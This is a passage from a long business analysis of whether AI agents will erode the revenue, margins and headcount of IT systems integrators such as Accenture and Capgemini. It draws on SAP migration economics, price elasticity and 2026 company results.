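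Accenture's own statements are consistent with this, though the firm has a strong incentive to reassure investors. In a March 2026 conference call, Sweet said that revenue and headcount had not grown in step since about 2015, when software that imitates clicks on a screen began to replace some manual work. She also said that some projects at one large client were moving 50 percent faster with AI (Accenture, *Second Quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Transcript*, 2026). Fairfield (2026), in *Accenture CEO*, reports that by October she was describing a strategy to "lean into these efficiencies".

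Revenue per employee rose 7 percent in the quarter to November 2025, but that is weak evidence of AI's effect. Park attributed most of the increase to workforce changes, which had cost hundreds of millions of dollars in severance, and expected the increase to slow as the firm hired people with new skills.

Tessera's argument gets more support from a different remark by Sweet, who said in June that clients are slow to change how they buy services they have bought for years, and that different pricing is easier to introduce in new categories. Accenture is therefore buying software businesses whose revenue doesn't depend on headcount. The three security companies it agreed to buy or take control of that month had $208 million in annual recurring revenue, about 0.3 percent of Accenture's total revenue. Accenture can adopt new ways of charging, but for now it is doing much of that outside the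 work that agents threaten most.

Firms may also find it easier to change their price list than their staffing pyramid. Maister says people join consulting firms for a career, so a firm has to grow to keep promoting them. The invented firm must double in size every four years to provide the promotions it has promised. Each year, five of its 20 juniors complete their four years of training, and it promotes four of them to manager. With seven juniors, fewer than two would finish each year, and the firm would have to recruit managers elsewhere or run fewer projects.

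The same shortage could affect integrators that use agents successfully, because they will still need people who can tell when an agent has dropped a business rule. Many of today's experts learned to do that through routine work. Accenture is still training such people. It promoted about 124,000 of its 798,000 people in the 2026 financial year and plans to keep hiring entry-level staff in 2027, although it expects its workforce to grow more slowly.

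## Who could replace the integrators

Accenture's 798,000 employees are expensive, but they also protect it from rivals, because few other firms could send several hundred trained consultants to one client. Premise 5 is that others can now do the integrators' work. That depends on what integrators have, besides a large workforce, that their possible replacements lack.

### The integrator's own moat

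SAP's moat is the cost of leaving its software. But the pump manufacturer could stay with SAP for thirty years and still hire a different integrator for every project, so an integrator's moat is whatever lets it win contracts at profitable prices when other firms can bid for them.

Size matters because a migration needs most of its people for only a year or two. A large integrator can supply 60 trained consultants and later move them to another client. Agents weaken this advantage because they are best at the tasks that occupy junior staff. But integrators' own reports imply that agents reduce the labor needed by roughly a sixth. That would still leave a team of 50, which a small rival would find almost as hard to supply as 60.

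An integrator that has moved twenty manufacturers to S/4HANA also knows what tends to go wrong. Forrester argues that agents need this knowledge of clients' processes and data, so they could make it more valuable. But much of the knowledge belongs to individual consultants, who can leave. If a start-up needed only six experienced people instead of sixty, it could realistically hire them.

SAP certifies consultants and partner firms, and clients use the certificates to narrow down the bidders. AI agents don't affect this much. Certification protects integrators from newcomers only as long as SAP chooses not to certify the newcomers, and it doesn't protect integrators from SAP itself.

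A client also pays an integrator to have someone to blame if a programme fails. The client can claim damages, and the executive who chose a famous firm can defend the choice. AI agents may make this more valuable, because a company that lets an agent change its ledger will want someone to answer for the agent's mistakes.

Long relationships save clients and integrators from starting again. Deloitte signed a master agreement with Zimmer Biomet, an American maker of medical devices, in 2011 and signed an order for S/4HANA work under it ten years later, according to UpperEdge's *Deloitte's Defense Unfolds*. AI agents give clients a reason to reopen such agreements. Greg Meyers of Bristol Myers Squibb told the Financial Times that his company has pressed its advisers to change their teams because new people on an account are more open to other ways of charging.

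### Clients that do the work themselves

Bayer is the closest public example of a company taking over its own migration, but it still uses consultants alongside its 30 agents. Commerzbank plans to invest €600 million in AI by 2030 and expects to save €500 million a year, partly from its consulting bill, according to the Financial Times report in The Irish Times. Its head of AI, Oliver Dörler, gave another reason to keep work inside the bank when he said consultants often "learn more from us than we learn from them". What they learn may then help a competitor.

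Two other European banks have already cut their spending on external consultants. UniCredit's fell 24 percent in the first half of 2026, and Société Générale reported a 9 percent decline. Actual cuts are better evidence than a plan, but these figures cover consultants of every kind and don't show how much of the decline came from AI.

SharkNinja, a household appliance company with $6.4 billion in revenue, also says it spends less on consultants. It recently finished an eight-week project that used technology from Palantir, a data analysis company, to analyse its promotions and media spending. Amazon Web Services is building another analysis tool for it. Its chief executive, Mark Barrocas, said that working directly with technology firms and his own managers was more effective than hiring a consultant who may not know the business. SharkNinja has therefore given part of the consultants' work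 to other suppliers. A fault in a promotions analysis would also do much less harm than one in the ledger.

The main objection to doing a migration in-house is that the work is temporary. Suppose the manufacturer needs 60 specialists for two years and migrates once every fifteen years. Permanent hires would have no migration work for the other thirteen years, whereas an integrator can send its specialists to other clients. With a team of 50 the manufacturer would have almost the same problem, but it could keep a team of six busy with upgrades and repairs afterwards.

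Maintenance suits in-house teams better because it never stops. Meyers said the cost of the support that consulting firms often provide was "collapsing", and that contracts for outside firms to monitor his company's cyber security were "going away" because AI does much of the monitoring. An integrator could therefore keep a client's migration work but lose the years of maintenance that usually follow.

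Some companies are instead moving work to outside firms. British American Tobacco is outsourcing 3,500 roles to firms including Accenture as part of a savings programme focused on AI. Even a company that wants to use more AI may prefer to pay someone else to reorganise its routine work.

### SAP as a rival to its partners

SAP knows its own software better than any integrator does, and it now sells AI agents for each stage of a migration. Its finance chief, Dominik Asam, predicted that AI would "massively displace" parts of consulting. SAP wants its tools to reduce the hours consultants bill, or to let customers do without consultants.

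SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, said there was a chance that nobody would be developing software at SAP within three or four years, according to ERP Today's *SAP Says AI Could Replace Its Coders*. If he is even partly right, partners that earn their money mainly by writing custom code are in trouble. ERP Today expects the value to move to process design, data modelling, controls and testing.

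SAP also helps other firms compete for this work. Its venture arm, SAP.io, took part in a $31.5 million funding round for Nova Intelligence, a start-up whose agents analyse and rewrite SAP custom code, as Fortune (2026) reported. SAP has a partnership with Palantir for moves from ECC to S/4HANA. Forrester says the partnership "rattled the services industry" because integrators could have built the same capability themselves.

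But SAP can benefit from cheaper integration without doing the work itself. Suppose the manufacturer has $60 million for a migration, of which $40 million would go to an integrator and $20 million to SAP for software. If agents reduce the integrator's bill to $30 million, the manufacturer has $10 million left, and SAP can try to sell it more software. SAP could instead take over the $30 million contract, but it would earn the low margins that led it to leave such work to partners. It gains most if competition among its partners keeps their prices low.

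A large integrator usually has teams for several vendors' software, so a firm that lost its SAP work to SAP would have less reason to recommend SAP's products. That would hurt SAP most while thousands of ECC customers are deciding which software to move to. There seem to be no public figures on how much of SAP's sales depend on partners, so it is unclear how much this risk deters SAP from taking over their work. Asam's prediction could still come true if SAP's tools made the work cheaper to do and integrators kept doing it at lower prices.

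### Tessera's six people

Tessera Labs makes the boldest claim, that six people can do the work of sixty. Its founder, Kabir Nagrecha, has a doctorate in computer science and worked on AI systems at Meta. His co-founder, Ming Chang, is a former SAP executive who spent more than a decade supporting large companies' SAP programmes. The company raised $60 million in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz, according to ERP Today's *Can AI Break the ERP Change-Order Cycle?*.

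The figure comes from Nagrecha's a16z essay, and a16z says in the small print that it has not independently verified third-party information. The essay doesn't name a project in which the six people did the work, or identify who estimated that it would have needed sixty.

Nagrecha named Merck and Xerox as Tessera customers and said other Fortune 500 companies were running trials, according to Particle.news' *Tessera Labs Raises $60 Million to Automate Enterprise IT Overhauls*, which summarises a Forbes article. Tessera Labs describes one customer as a top-five biopharmaceutical company in the middle of a multi-year ERP programme. This suggests that serious buyers are interested, but neither Merck nor Xerox seems to have published results.

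Tessera's other claims differ in scope, so it is unclear exactly what it has measured. According to ERP Today, Tessera says early customers cut their timelines "from years to weeks" and their costs by more than half. The claim in the Forbes summary is only that agents can cut months of coding to weeks, which is plausible. Finishing a whole migration in weeks would also require the client's own work to speed up as much as the coding.

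The cost claim is also hard to reconcile with the claim about staff. At $300 an hour, the consultant rate in Nagrecha's essay, sixty people working 2,000 hours a year for two years would cost $72 million. A client that saved half would pay $36 million for the work of six people, which is $1,500 an hour even if they also needed two years. Unless the saving were well above half, Tessera would be keeping a large share of the savings, spending a great deal on models, or leaving much of the work to others.

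The most useful evidence would be a client's own account of a finished migration, including the hours its staff and any other consultants spent, the faults in the first months, and the auditor's opinion. ERP Today similarly asks how much work remained with consultants and what evidence Tessera produced of testing and savings. Until a client publishes such an account, the claim justifies a trial of Tessera but is a poor basis for predicting what will happen to Accenture.

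### The AI laboratories' services firms

Anthropic and OpenAI have both set up firms that send engineers to work inside client companies, a practice long associated with Palantir. In *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture*, Lichtenberg (2026) described Anthropic's firm as direct competition for the world's largest consultancies. According to Hellman & Friedman (2026), one of the private equity firms behind the venture, Anthropic launched it in July as Ode and built it around Fractional AI, a services company the venture bought in May. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy* that Ode made another acquisition in August.

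In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its Deployment Company and the purchase of Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. A second purchase, Northslope, brought the total to hundreds of engineers, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). Anthropic is also planning a European consultancy with the private equity firm Hg, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (2026).

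| Firm | Main backers | Money | Engineers | Intended clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ode | Anthropic, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman | $1.5 billion planned | About 160 | Mid-sized companies |
| OpenAI Deployment Company | OpenAI (majority owner), TPG | More than $4 billion | Hundreds | Organisations with complex operations |
| European consultancy, due by the end of 2026 | Anthropic, Hg | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Business software firms and other white-collar industries |

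The number of Ode engineers comes from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter summarising a Wall Street Journal report. Accenture has about 5,000 employees for every Ode engineer. Many of those employees do other kinds of work, but even if each Ode engineer could do the work of ten consultants, Ode would match only 1,600 consultants. Its owners have the money to expand, but these ventures are still working out how to hire enough engineers and how to charge clients, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*.

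The work also differs from an ERP migration. In one of OpenAI's examples, an engineer helped the Spanish bank BBVA build a credit-risk analysis tool that the bank's own team had been working on for months. The tool's accuracy rose from below 60 percent to 80 percent, according to a Wall Street Journal article cited in 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*. BBVA is a founding partner of the Deployment Company, so it is not a neutral source. OpenAI usually sends one to five engineers to a client. That may be enough to build a new tool, but a migration also has to reproduce thousands of old rules and keep the factories running.

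Both labs still need the integrators to reach large companies. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) says that firms such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC lead this work for the largest enterprises, and gives mid-sized manufacturers and community banks as examples of Ode's clients. OpenAI's Deployment Company counts Capgemini, McKinsey and Bain & Company among its investors. OpenAI is also putting $150 million into a partner network that includes Accenture, and IBM's consultants will deploy OpenAI's services (Greiner, 2026, *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services*).

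A laboratory earns money whenever a client uses its model, whoever installs it. It can therefore gain more from partnering with an integrator that has thousands of trained consultants than from competing with it. The same incentive could one day hurt integrators, because a laboratory could offer engineers at a loss to increase the use of its models. For now, the pump manufacturer might hire Ode to build an agent that handles late orders, but it would still need someone else to move its systems off ECC.

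### What clients say they want

Many clients are unhappy with their current firms. In a survey of technology consulting clients by the market research firm Source Global, only one in three said that an IT transformation project overseen by outside advisers had been wholly successful. That is a strict test, since a project that met nearly all its aims would fail it. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which also do consulting, scored lower for satisfaction than IT specialists such as Accenture.

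The share of clients planning to use the Big Four more in the next twelve months fell from 80 percent to 55 percent in a year. Nicholas Jotischky, Source Global's head of market trends, thinks clients increasingly want to cut out middlemen. He said they wonder why they can't "just go straight to a technology firm" that already works with the Big Four.

These firms' revenue can grow despite a drop of 25 percentage points in the share of clients planning to use them more. Suppose 100 clients each spend $10 million a year with the firms, those who plan to use them more spend 5 percent more, and everyone else spends 5 percent less. Total spending rises by 3 percent if 80 clients are in the first group, and by 0.5 percent if 55 are. The published figures don't show how much anyone plans to spend, or how many of the other 45 percent plan to spend less.

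Surveys of intentions can reveal a change of mood before it reaches contracts, which can run for years, but they are poor at predicting what clients will do when they have to choose. Giving a start-up your ledger is much riskier than telling a researcher that you would like to avoid middlemen. Source Global could test its own question by checking how many of the 80 percent did spend more the following year. The decline may also help other integrators, since a client tired of Deloitte can go to Accenture.

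### A firm that can be sued

In September 2025, Zimmer Biomet sued Deloitte in New York for $172 million over its new S/4HANA system. Loeb & Loeb (2025), the law firm that represents Zimmer Biomet, says that Deloitte won the project with false assurances about its skills and methods, then assigned unskilled and inexperienced people. If that is true, Zimmer Biomet benefited little from Deloitte's experience with other clients, because the people who had that experience were working elsewhere.

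The work order scheduled launches in North America from late 2022 to mid-2023 and tied payments to each stage. The system went live there in July 2024, according to State of Flux's *Zimmer Biomet’s Major Transformation Disrupted by Weak Supplier Management*. The complaint describes disruption in warehouses, order processing and finance, where staff had to use manual workarounds.

Zimmer Biomet wants to recover $94 million in fees, $15 million that Deloitte billed while trying to fix the errors, and $72 million in other costs after the launch, according to Becker's Spine Review's *Deloitte asks court to throw out $172M Zimmer lawsuit*. These amounts add up to $181 million, not the $172 million in the title, so some may overlap. Deloitte asked the court in November 2025 to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that Zimmer Biomet had not properly notified it of the breach. No ruling seems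 to be public, and the allegations remain unproven.

If a migration fails, a client that did the work itself has nobody to sue, and one that hired a start-up may not be able to collect damages. Tessera's entire $60 million funding round would cover only about a third of Zimmer Biomet's claim. How much this matters depends on how likely a migration is to fail.

Suppose an established integrator charges $94 million and has a one-in-ten chance of a failure that costs the client a further $172 million. If the client could recover half of that loss in court, the right to sue would be worth $8.6 million (0.1 × $86 million), and the expected cost of the project would be $102.6 million. A start-up that charged half the price and couldn't pay any damages would still be cheaper if its chance of failure were below about 32 percent. Liability alone therefore gives the integrator little protection against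 a rival that can do the work for half as much.

A client is unlikely to recover its larger losses in court. Analysts estimated that Zimmer Biomet's market value fell by about $2 billion, according to State of Flux, although the company expected the problems to affect only one percent of its revenue. For a client that counts a loss of that size as part of the damage, the start-up is the better choice only if its chance of failure is below about 12 percent, which is barely higher than the established firm's. A large client may then reasonably pay twice as much for a firm with a long record, and a start-up can overcome this disadvantage only by completing migrations.

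In the meantime, an established integrator could hire a start-up as a subcontractor and accept liability for its work. ERP Today thinks Tessera could become a tool within larger programmes led by consultants. The integrator would keep the client and the risk, but could no longer bill the hours of sixty consultants.

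## Whether cheaper integration creates enough new work

An integrator that can no longer bill sixty consultants' hours on one project could make up the lost hours with more projects. The argument's last premise is that it won't find enough of them. Tessera's founder and the heads of Accenture and Capgemini all expect cheap integration to produce a great many new projects. Whether they are right depends largely on how much demand grows as prices fall.

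### Price elasticity of demand

Price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity customers buy divided by the percentage fall in price, for a small price change. At an elasticity of 0.5, cutting the price by 1 percent brings in 0.5 percent more projects. Economists call demand elastic when the figure is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1.

Suppose integrators sell 100 projects a year at $10 million each, and the price falls 40 percent to $6 million. They now need 167 projects, 67 percent more, to take in the same $1 billion. If the elasticity *e* is the same at every price, revenue changes by a factor of

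(new price ÷ old price)^(1 − *e*).

| Elasticity | Number of projects | Revenue | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +29% | −23% | −23% |
| 1 | +67% | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | +115% | +29% | +29% |

Hours change in proportion to revenue here because the hourly rate stays the same, so a project that costs 40 percent less also takes 40 percent fewer hours. This no longer holds if an integrator keeps part of the saving. If hours per project fall 40 percent but the price falls only 20 percent, an elasticity of 1.5 gives 40 percent more projects, 12 percent more revenue and 16 percent fewer total hours. The integrator's shareholders would be better off, but it would still need fewer people.

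Integrators now report savings well below 40 percent. Their figures imply a saving of about 16 percent, at which they would need 19 percent more projects to keep revenue level. Revenue would fall 8 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise 9 percent at 1.5. Either change would be hard to see in company accounts if it were spread over a few years.

The integrator's bill is also only part of what the client pays. Suppose the pump manufacturer's migration costs $80 million, with $40 million going to the integrator, $20 million to SAP and $20 million to the manufacturer's own staff. If the integrator's bill falls 40 percent, the total falls only 20 percent, to $64 million. Clients decide based on the total, so their demand would need an elasticity of about 2.3 to keep the integrator's revenue from falling. Nobody seems to have measured this elasticity for ERP projects, but 2.3 would be high.

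### Projects that a lower price could bring in

A company normally goes ahead with a project when it expects the benefit to exceed the cost, so demand is elastic if many projects fall just short of that at today's prices. Suppose 100 companies are considering a $10 million project, and 20 expect a benefit above $10 million. If another 20 expect a benefit between $6 million and $10 million, cutting the price to $6 million doubles the number of projects and raises revenue from $200 million to $240 million. If only another ten do, revenue falls to $180 million.

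Many ERP projects are candidates for that middle group. Thousands of companies are still on ECC, and some are waiting because the move costs too much. Many also run old warehouse or payroll systems that work badly but were never worth $10 million to replace. Smaller companies are another source of new work. In June 2026 Accenture launched a business for companies with annual revenue between $300 million and $3 billion, a market it values at $240 billion. Julie Sweet said these clients often need solutions that are faster to deploy and more repeatable (Accenture's June call). Agents should help provide those.

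Installing AI also creates work, but this has little to do with elasticity, because companies would want that work done even if integration had not become cheaper. An agent that orders motors needs clean data and working interfaces. Sweet said that at least half of Accenture's advanced AI projects lead to a data project. Capgemini (2026) reports that clients are modernising their technology and data before they introduce agents. According to Fairfield, more than 400 clients began their first advanced AI work with Accenture in the year to August 2026.

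### Limits on new demand

A company that has moved from ECC to S/4HANA doesn't need to do it again, however cheap migration becomes. Suppose 10,000 companies still have to move, 1,000 do so each year, and each pays $10 million. Integrators earn $10 billion a year for ten years. If the price falls to $6 million and 1,667 companies now move each year, annual revenue is still $10 billion, but the work runs out after six years, so total revenue falls from $100 billion to $60 billion. Annual revenue over those six years would imply an elasticity of 1, even though the lower price had only made companies migrate sooner.

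SAP's support deadlines have a similar effect, because they bring forward projects companies would otherwise do later. They also make demand less sensitive to price, since a company that has to move before its support ends will pay roughly whatever the move costs.

Clients' budgets also limit how much new work integrators get. Sweet said in June that even with AI, these budgets "haven't been increasing" and that clients are spending the money differently. If a client with a fixed budget spends every saving on more integration, its demand has an elasticity of exactly 1 and the integrators' revenue stays level. But the client may spend some of the saving on tokens or more SAP software, which would reduce the integrators' revenue.

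Clients can also do the extra projects themselves, so cheaper integration can create new work that doesn't go to integrators. Jacob Thaysen, who runs the gene sequencing company Illumina, told the Financial Times that AI lets his company "take a stab" at more projects before it needs "the big implementers" (The Irish Times).

The client's own managers may be the tightest constraint. A finance department that needs four months to test one migration can't test three at once, even if all three are cheap. Demand is probably inelastic for large ERP migrations, but it could well be elastic for smaller projects that companies have put off for years. An integrator's future then depends on how much of its revenue comes from each.

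### The offshoring precedent

Integrators have survived large falls in price before. Capgemini's Aiman Ezzat told the Financial Times that his firm had become more productive, standardised its work and moved much of it to countries with lower wages. He said he would need "three or four times more people" if the firm still worked as it did 20 years ago.

Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *Capgemini Q3 revenue rises 11.7% as AI demand drives second upgrade* that Capgemini had 417,500 employees at the end of September 2026. Ezzat estimates that the old methods would require between 1.25 million and 1.67 million. That estimate implies that the labour needed for a given piece of work has fallen by 5 to 7 percent a year. At that pace, a 40 percent saving would take seven to nine years, and the 16 percent that integrators report today would take about three.

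The precedent is reassuring if AI continues to save labour at today's modest rate. But if AI saves 40 percent of labour within three years, Capgemini would have to find new work two to three times as fast as it has in the past.

Integrators don't publish what they charge for comparable projects, so revenue per employee is the closest public measure of their prices. Capgemini's latest acquisitions show how offshoring affects that figure. In late 2025 the firm took over WNS, an outsourcing company whose staff run clients' business processes.

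| Capgemini | September 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 354,700 | 421,000 | 417,500 |
| Share of employees offshore | 60% | 66% | |
| Quarterly revenue | €5.39 billion | | €6.07 billion |
| Quarterly revenue per employee | €15,200 | | €14,500 |

Between September 2025 (Capgemini, 2025) and March 2026 (Capgemini, 2026), Capgemini added about 66,000 people offshore and only 300 elsewhere. Over the full year, revenue per employee fell 4 percent while total revenue and headcount both rose. Integrators have learned to expect this pattern from cheaper labour, and on this point the comparison with AI begins to fail.

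Offshoring makes an hour of work cheaper, whereas an agent removes the hour. Suppose each of them lowers the price of a project by 40 percent:

| Elasticity | Revenue in both cases | Hours after offshoring | Hours after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −23% | +29% | −23% |
| 1 | No change | +67% | No change |
| 1.5 | +29% | +115% | +29% |

Offshoring raises total hours even when demand is inelastic, because every extra project needs a full team. With AI, hours rise only if revenue rises. An integrator can therefore expect far less headcount growth from AI than it got from offshoring, even in the best case. Moving a job to India doesn't eliminate it, so Ezzat's "three or four times" must come mainly from the productivity gains he mentioned.

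Offshoring also favoured large integrators over their clients, because it required recruiters, offices and managers in another country. A manufacturer that migrates its software once in fifteen years had little reason to set all that up, but it can start using a coding agent immediately, and so can SAP or Tessera.

Lower prices caused only part of the growth of the past 20 years, because companies were buying much more software anyway. Cheaper labour clearly helped, since large cost-cutting deals drove the industry's growth for decades, according to Business Standard's *Accenture bets on AI, targets mid-single-digit growth for next two years* (2026). The article describes AI revenue as still too small and irregular to replace those deals.

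### Four measures of a threat

People who say AI "threatens" integrators may mean that it will reduce their revenue, profit margins, headcount or share prices. These can move in different directions. For example, an integrator that keeps half the saving on a fixed-price contract can cut staff and raise its margin, while its shares fall because investors expect the next contract to be worth less.

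| | Revenue growth | Operating margin | Headcount | Shares in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | 7% on a year earlier, quarter to August | 15.3%, up 0.2 points | About 798,000 in June, slower growth planned | Down 27% by late August, then up 16% on 1 October |
| Capgemini | 11.7% on a year earlier, quarter to September | 12.5% in the first half, up 0.1 points | 417,500, down 5,900 since December | Down 31% by late August |
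| TCS, Infosys and HCLTech | 0.5%, 1.2% and 2.3% on the previous quarter | 24% at TCS and 21% at Infosys, both steady | Strong hiring across the Indian industry, partly seasonal | Fifteen Indian firms down about 23% before their autumn results |

All the revenue growth rates exclude currency movements. The rates for the three Indian companies cover one quarter, so they look lower than the annual rates above them.

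### Revenue

The market as a whole is still growing. Source Global estimates that clients will spend $420 billion on technology consultants in 2026, 8 percent more than in 2025. Of that, $236 billion is for implementation, the work that agents threaten most, and $140 billion is for advice on new technology, including AI.

The 8 percent growth covers all three parts of the market, so it doesn't show that implementation is growing. Total spending in 2025 must have been about $389 billion. If implementation had stayed at $236 billion, the other two parts would have had to grow 20 percent to produce the same total, which is plausible in a year when companies rushed to install AI.

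Accenture had a weak spring and a strong summer. In the quarter to May, revenue rose 3 percent in local currency, to $18.7 billion, and new bookings fell 3 percent. Some of the weakness had nothing to do with AI. US federal government cuts took about one percentage point off growth, and the war in the Middle East reduced revenue by about $100 million, or roughly another half a point. Acquisitions were adding about 1.5 points over the year. Without these three effects, growth would still have been about 3 percent.

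The delayed deals are harder to separate from the effect of AI. Sweet said that a couple of large contracts to run clients' systems had slipped into the next financial year for reasons specific to those clients. A Citi analyst calculated that bookings for this kind of work were a little over $2 billion below expectations. Sweet's explanation may be right, but a client that expects agents to make the work cheaper next year also has a good reason to wait.

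In June Accenture forecast growth of 1 to 5 percent for the summer quarter. It grew 7 percent, according to AlphaSense's *Accenture PLC Earnings*. Growth improved partly because the federal cuts were by then a year old and no longer lowered the rate. Bookings rose to $22.2 billion, and full-year revenue reached $74.2 billion.

Accenture expects growth of 3 to 6 percent in the year to August 2027, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Accenture Q4 FY2026* (2026) reports. In June the firm said acquisitions would add slightly less than two points at the start of that year, which leaves 1 to 4 percent from its existing business. At an investor day in October it targeted at least mid-single-digit growth for the next two years and up to high single digits from the 2029 financial year. Sweet acknowledged there that AI efficiencies could affect the business "more than ever before", but said she believes new demand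 will far exceed what AI replaces.

Part of Accenture's growth may also have come from its rivals. Sweet said the firm took significant market share in the spring. An integrator that becomes cheaper or better can win contracts from others even if clients buy no more work in total, so Accenture's results are weak evidence that demand for the whole industry's work is elastic.

Capgemini's headline growth of 11.7 percent comes even more from acquisitions. Telecompaper's *Capgemini upgrades FY revenue outlook again after solid Q3* reports that the firm forecasts growth of 9 to 9.5 percent for 2026, or 4 to 4.5 percent without the five points from companies it bought. For the last quarter of the year, when the previous year's figures will also include WNS, Capgemini expects growth of 3 to 4 percent.

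Its core business, Applications & Technology, is the division closest to systems integration and made up 62 percent of revenue in 2024. Its growth slowed to 3.5 percent in the quarter to September 2026, from 5.7 percent a year earlier. The slowdown is consistent with the early stages of AI deflation, but a weak European economy could also explain it.

### AI deflation at the Indian firms

Indian integrators should feel AI deflation early because they sell so much routine programming and maintenance. EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) reports quarter-on-quarter revenue growth of 2.3 percent at HCLTech, 1.2 percent at Infosys and 0.5 percent at Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of them. Infosys cut its growth forecast for the year ending March 2027 to between 1 and 2 percent, according to IANS's *Infosys posts flat PAT at Rs 7,823 crore*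 (2026).

BNP Paribas India reviewed the results of 15 firms and found them weaker than they looked. Forecasts for the year fell only modestly, but they fell more sharply when acquisitions were excluded. IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026) reports that clients are demanding that firms pass on their productivity gains, which shrinks the older business and pushes prices down. BNP Paribas did not put a percentage on this deflation.

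By a rough estimate, Infosys's revenue from everything except AI work fell by about 1.3 percent in one quarter, or about 5 percent a year if that pace continues. *Infosys Q2 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026) reports that AI work rose from 8.2 to 10.5 percent of the company's revenue that quarter. Total revenue grew by 1.2 percent. If total revenue was 100 in the earlier quarter, revenue from everything except AI work therefore fell from 91.8 to about 90.6.

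This estimate of lost revenue includes losses from departing clients and cancelled projects as well as from lower prices. It is too high if Infosys relabelled existing projects as AI work, which any firm has an incentive to do while investors reward AI revenue. One quarter is also a short period. Still, 5 percent a year is close to Ezzat's estimate that Capgemini's labour needs fell by 5 to 7 percent, so on this evidence AI deflation has not yet gone far beyond what the industry is used to.

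The same calculation isn't possible for TCS or HCLTech. TCS reports AI revenue at an annual rate of $3.1 billion, more than 10 percent of its total. HCLTech reports $219 million from what it calls advanced AI, up 78 percent from a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026). The companies define AI revenue differently, so these figures shouldn't be used to rank them.

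A hypothetical decline of 5 percent a year illustrates how much new work Sweet's forecast requires. If Accenture's existing business shrank by that much, its $74.2 billion of revenue would fall to $70.5 billion. To grow 5 percent instead, it would need $77.9 billion, which means finding $7.4 billion of new work every year. Its revenue grew by $4.5 billion in its last financial year, net of any losses to AI deflation. The target is demanding but not absurd, and acquisitions can supply part of the new revenue.

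The weakness in India also has causes other than AI. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) lists economic uncertainty and geopolitical tension alongside AI's pressure on prices. Banks and insurers kept spending while many other industries held back, and AI alone wouldn't explain that difference, since banks have as much old code as other industries do.

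### Profit margins

So far margins show no sign of a crisis. Accenture's operating margin rose by 0.2 percentage points in both the spring and summer quarters. Capgemini (2026) reported a 0.1-point rise for the first half of the year. *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that TCS and Infosys kept their margins steady with help from AI and tighter cost control.

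However, a steady margin can hide falling prices. Indian firms earn much of their revenue in dollars and pay many of their staff in rupees, so a weaker rupee raises their profits, as Free Press Journal's *IT Sector Faces Muted Q2 Results* points out. If a firm has a 21 percent margin and half its costs in rupees, a 5 percent fall in the rupee against the dollar would raise its margin to about 23 percent. If clients then negotiated prices down by about 2 percent, the margin would return to about 21 percent.

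Venu Lambu, chief executive of the Indian firm LTM, said rivals are fighting for large traditional deals at prices that are becoming "a bit unmanageable". Smaller AI projects bring better margins, so a firm's average margin can stay steady while its traditional business becomes less profitable.

Different measures of profit can also move in opposite directions, and neither of the following changes is good evidence about AI. Capgemini's net profit fell 31 percent in the first half of 2026 because of higher expenses, according to dpa-AFX's *Capgemini H1 Net Profit Down 31%, Revenues Up 8.8%* (2026), although its operating margin rose. Accenture's operating income rose almost 40 percent in the summer, mainly because it had recorded large restructuring charges a year earlier.

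### Headcount

If agents are replacing consultants, headcount should eventually shrink or grow more slowly than revenue. Accenture's revenue per employee has risen, though partly because of its restructuring.

Capgemini's workforce fell by 5,900, or 1.4 percent, from about 423,400 in December 2025 to September 2026, while the business kept growing. Over the full year to September, the workforce grew by 62,800, but almost entirely because of WNS, which was already included in the December figure. The decline since December is small and could be due to normal staff turnover, but a firm using agents successfully would also show this pattern.

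Indian firms hired strongly in the same quarter. Ramkumar Ramamoorthy of the advisory firm Catalincs warned against treating the hiring as a sign of recovering demand, because new graduates usually start in the autumn. He also saw no material evidence that AI had changed how these firms operate or whom they employ. Both remarks suggest that AI's effects will show up late in headcount, and that prices on renewed contracts are a better early indicator.

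### What share prices can prove

Accenture's shares fell by as much as 20 percent on 18 June 2026, their worst day ever. Dina (2026), in *Accenture stock drops 20%, buys $4.18bn of cybersecurity*, attributes the fall to fears about AI, a weak forecast and the Iran war. Jain and Khandelwal (2026), in *Accenture postQ*, put more weight on poor bookings and the narrower forecast.

A share price can fall that much without investors expecting a collapse. In a standard model, a share is worth next year's profit divided by (*r* − *g*), where *r* is the annual return investors require and *g* is the rate at which they expect profits to grow forever. With *r* at 9 percent and *g* at 4 percent, the share is worth 20 times the profit. If investors lower *g* to 3 percent, it is worth 16.7 times the profit, a fall of 17 percent, even if the firm hasn't lost any clients.

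An increase in *r* from 9 to 10 percent has the same effect. The price alone can't show whether investors are worried about AI in ten years' time or want a higher return because of a war.

Investors also changed their minds quickly, even though AI agents had not become less capable. On 1 October, after the summer results, Accenture's shares rose 15.8 percent to $212.30, according to Insider Monkey's *Accenture (ACN) Soars 15.8% as Q4 Earnings, AI Bookings Crush Disruption Fears*. That was above the average of $198.84 that Accenture had paid for its own shares in the spring, before the record fall.

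When several firms' shares fall together, it is weaker evidence than it looks. BFM Bourse's *Son grand rival Accenture s'effondre à Wall Street après des résultats décevants* reports that Capgemini's shares dropped 8 percent in June on Accenture's results. They rose 10 percent in October, again on Accenture's news. Capgemini had announced nothing on either occasion. Investors were applying one firm's results to another, so the June falls in the two firms' shares amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

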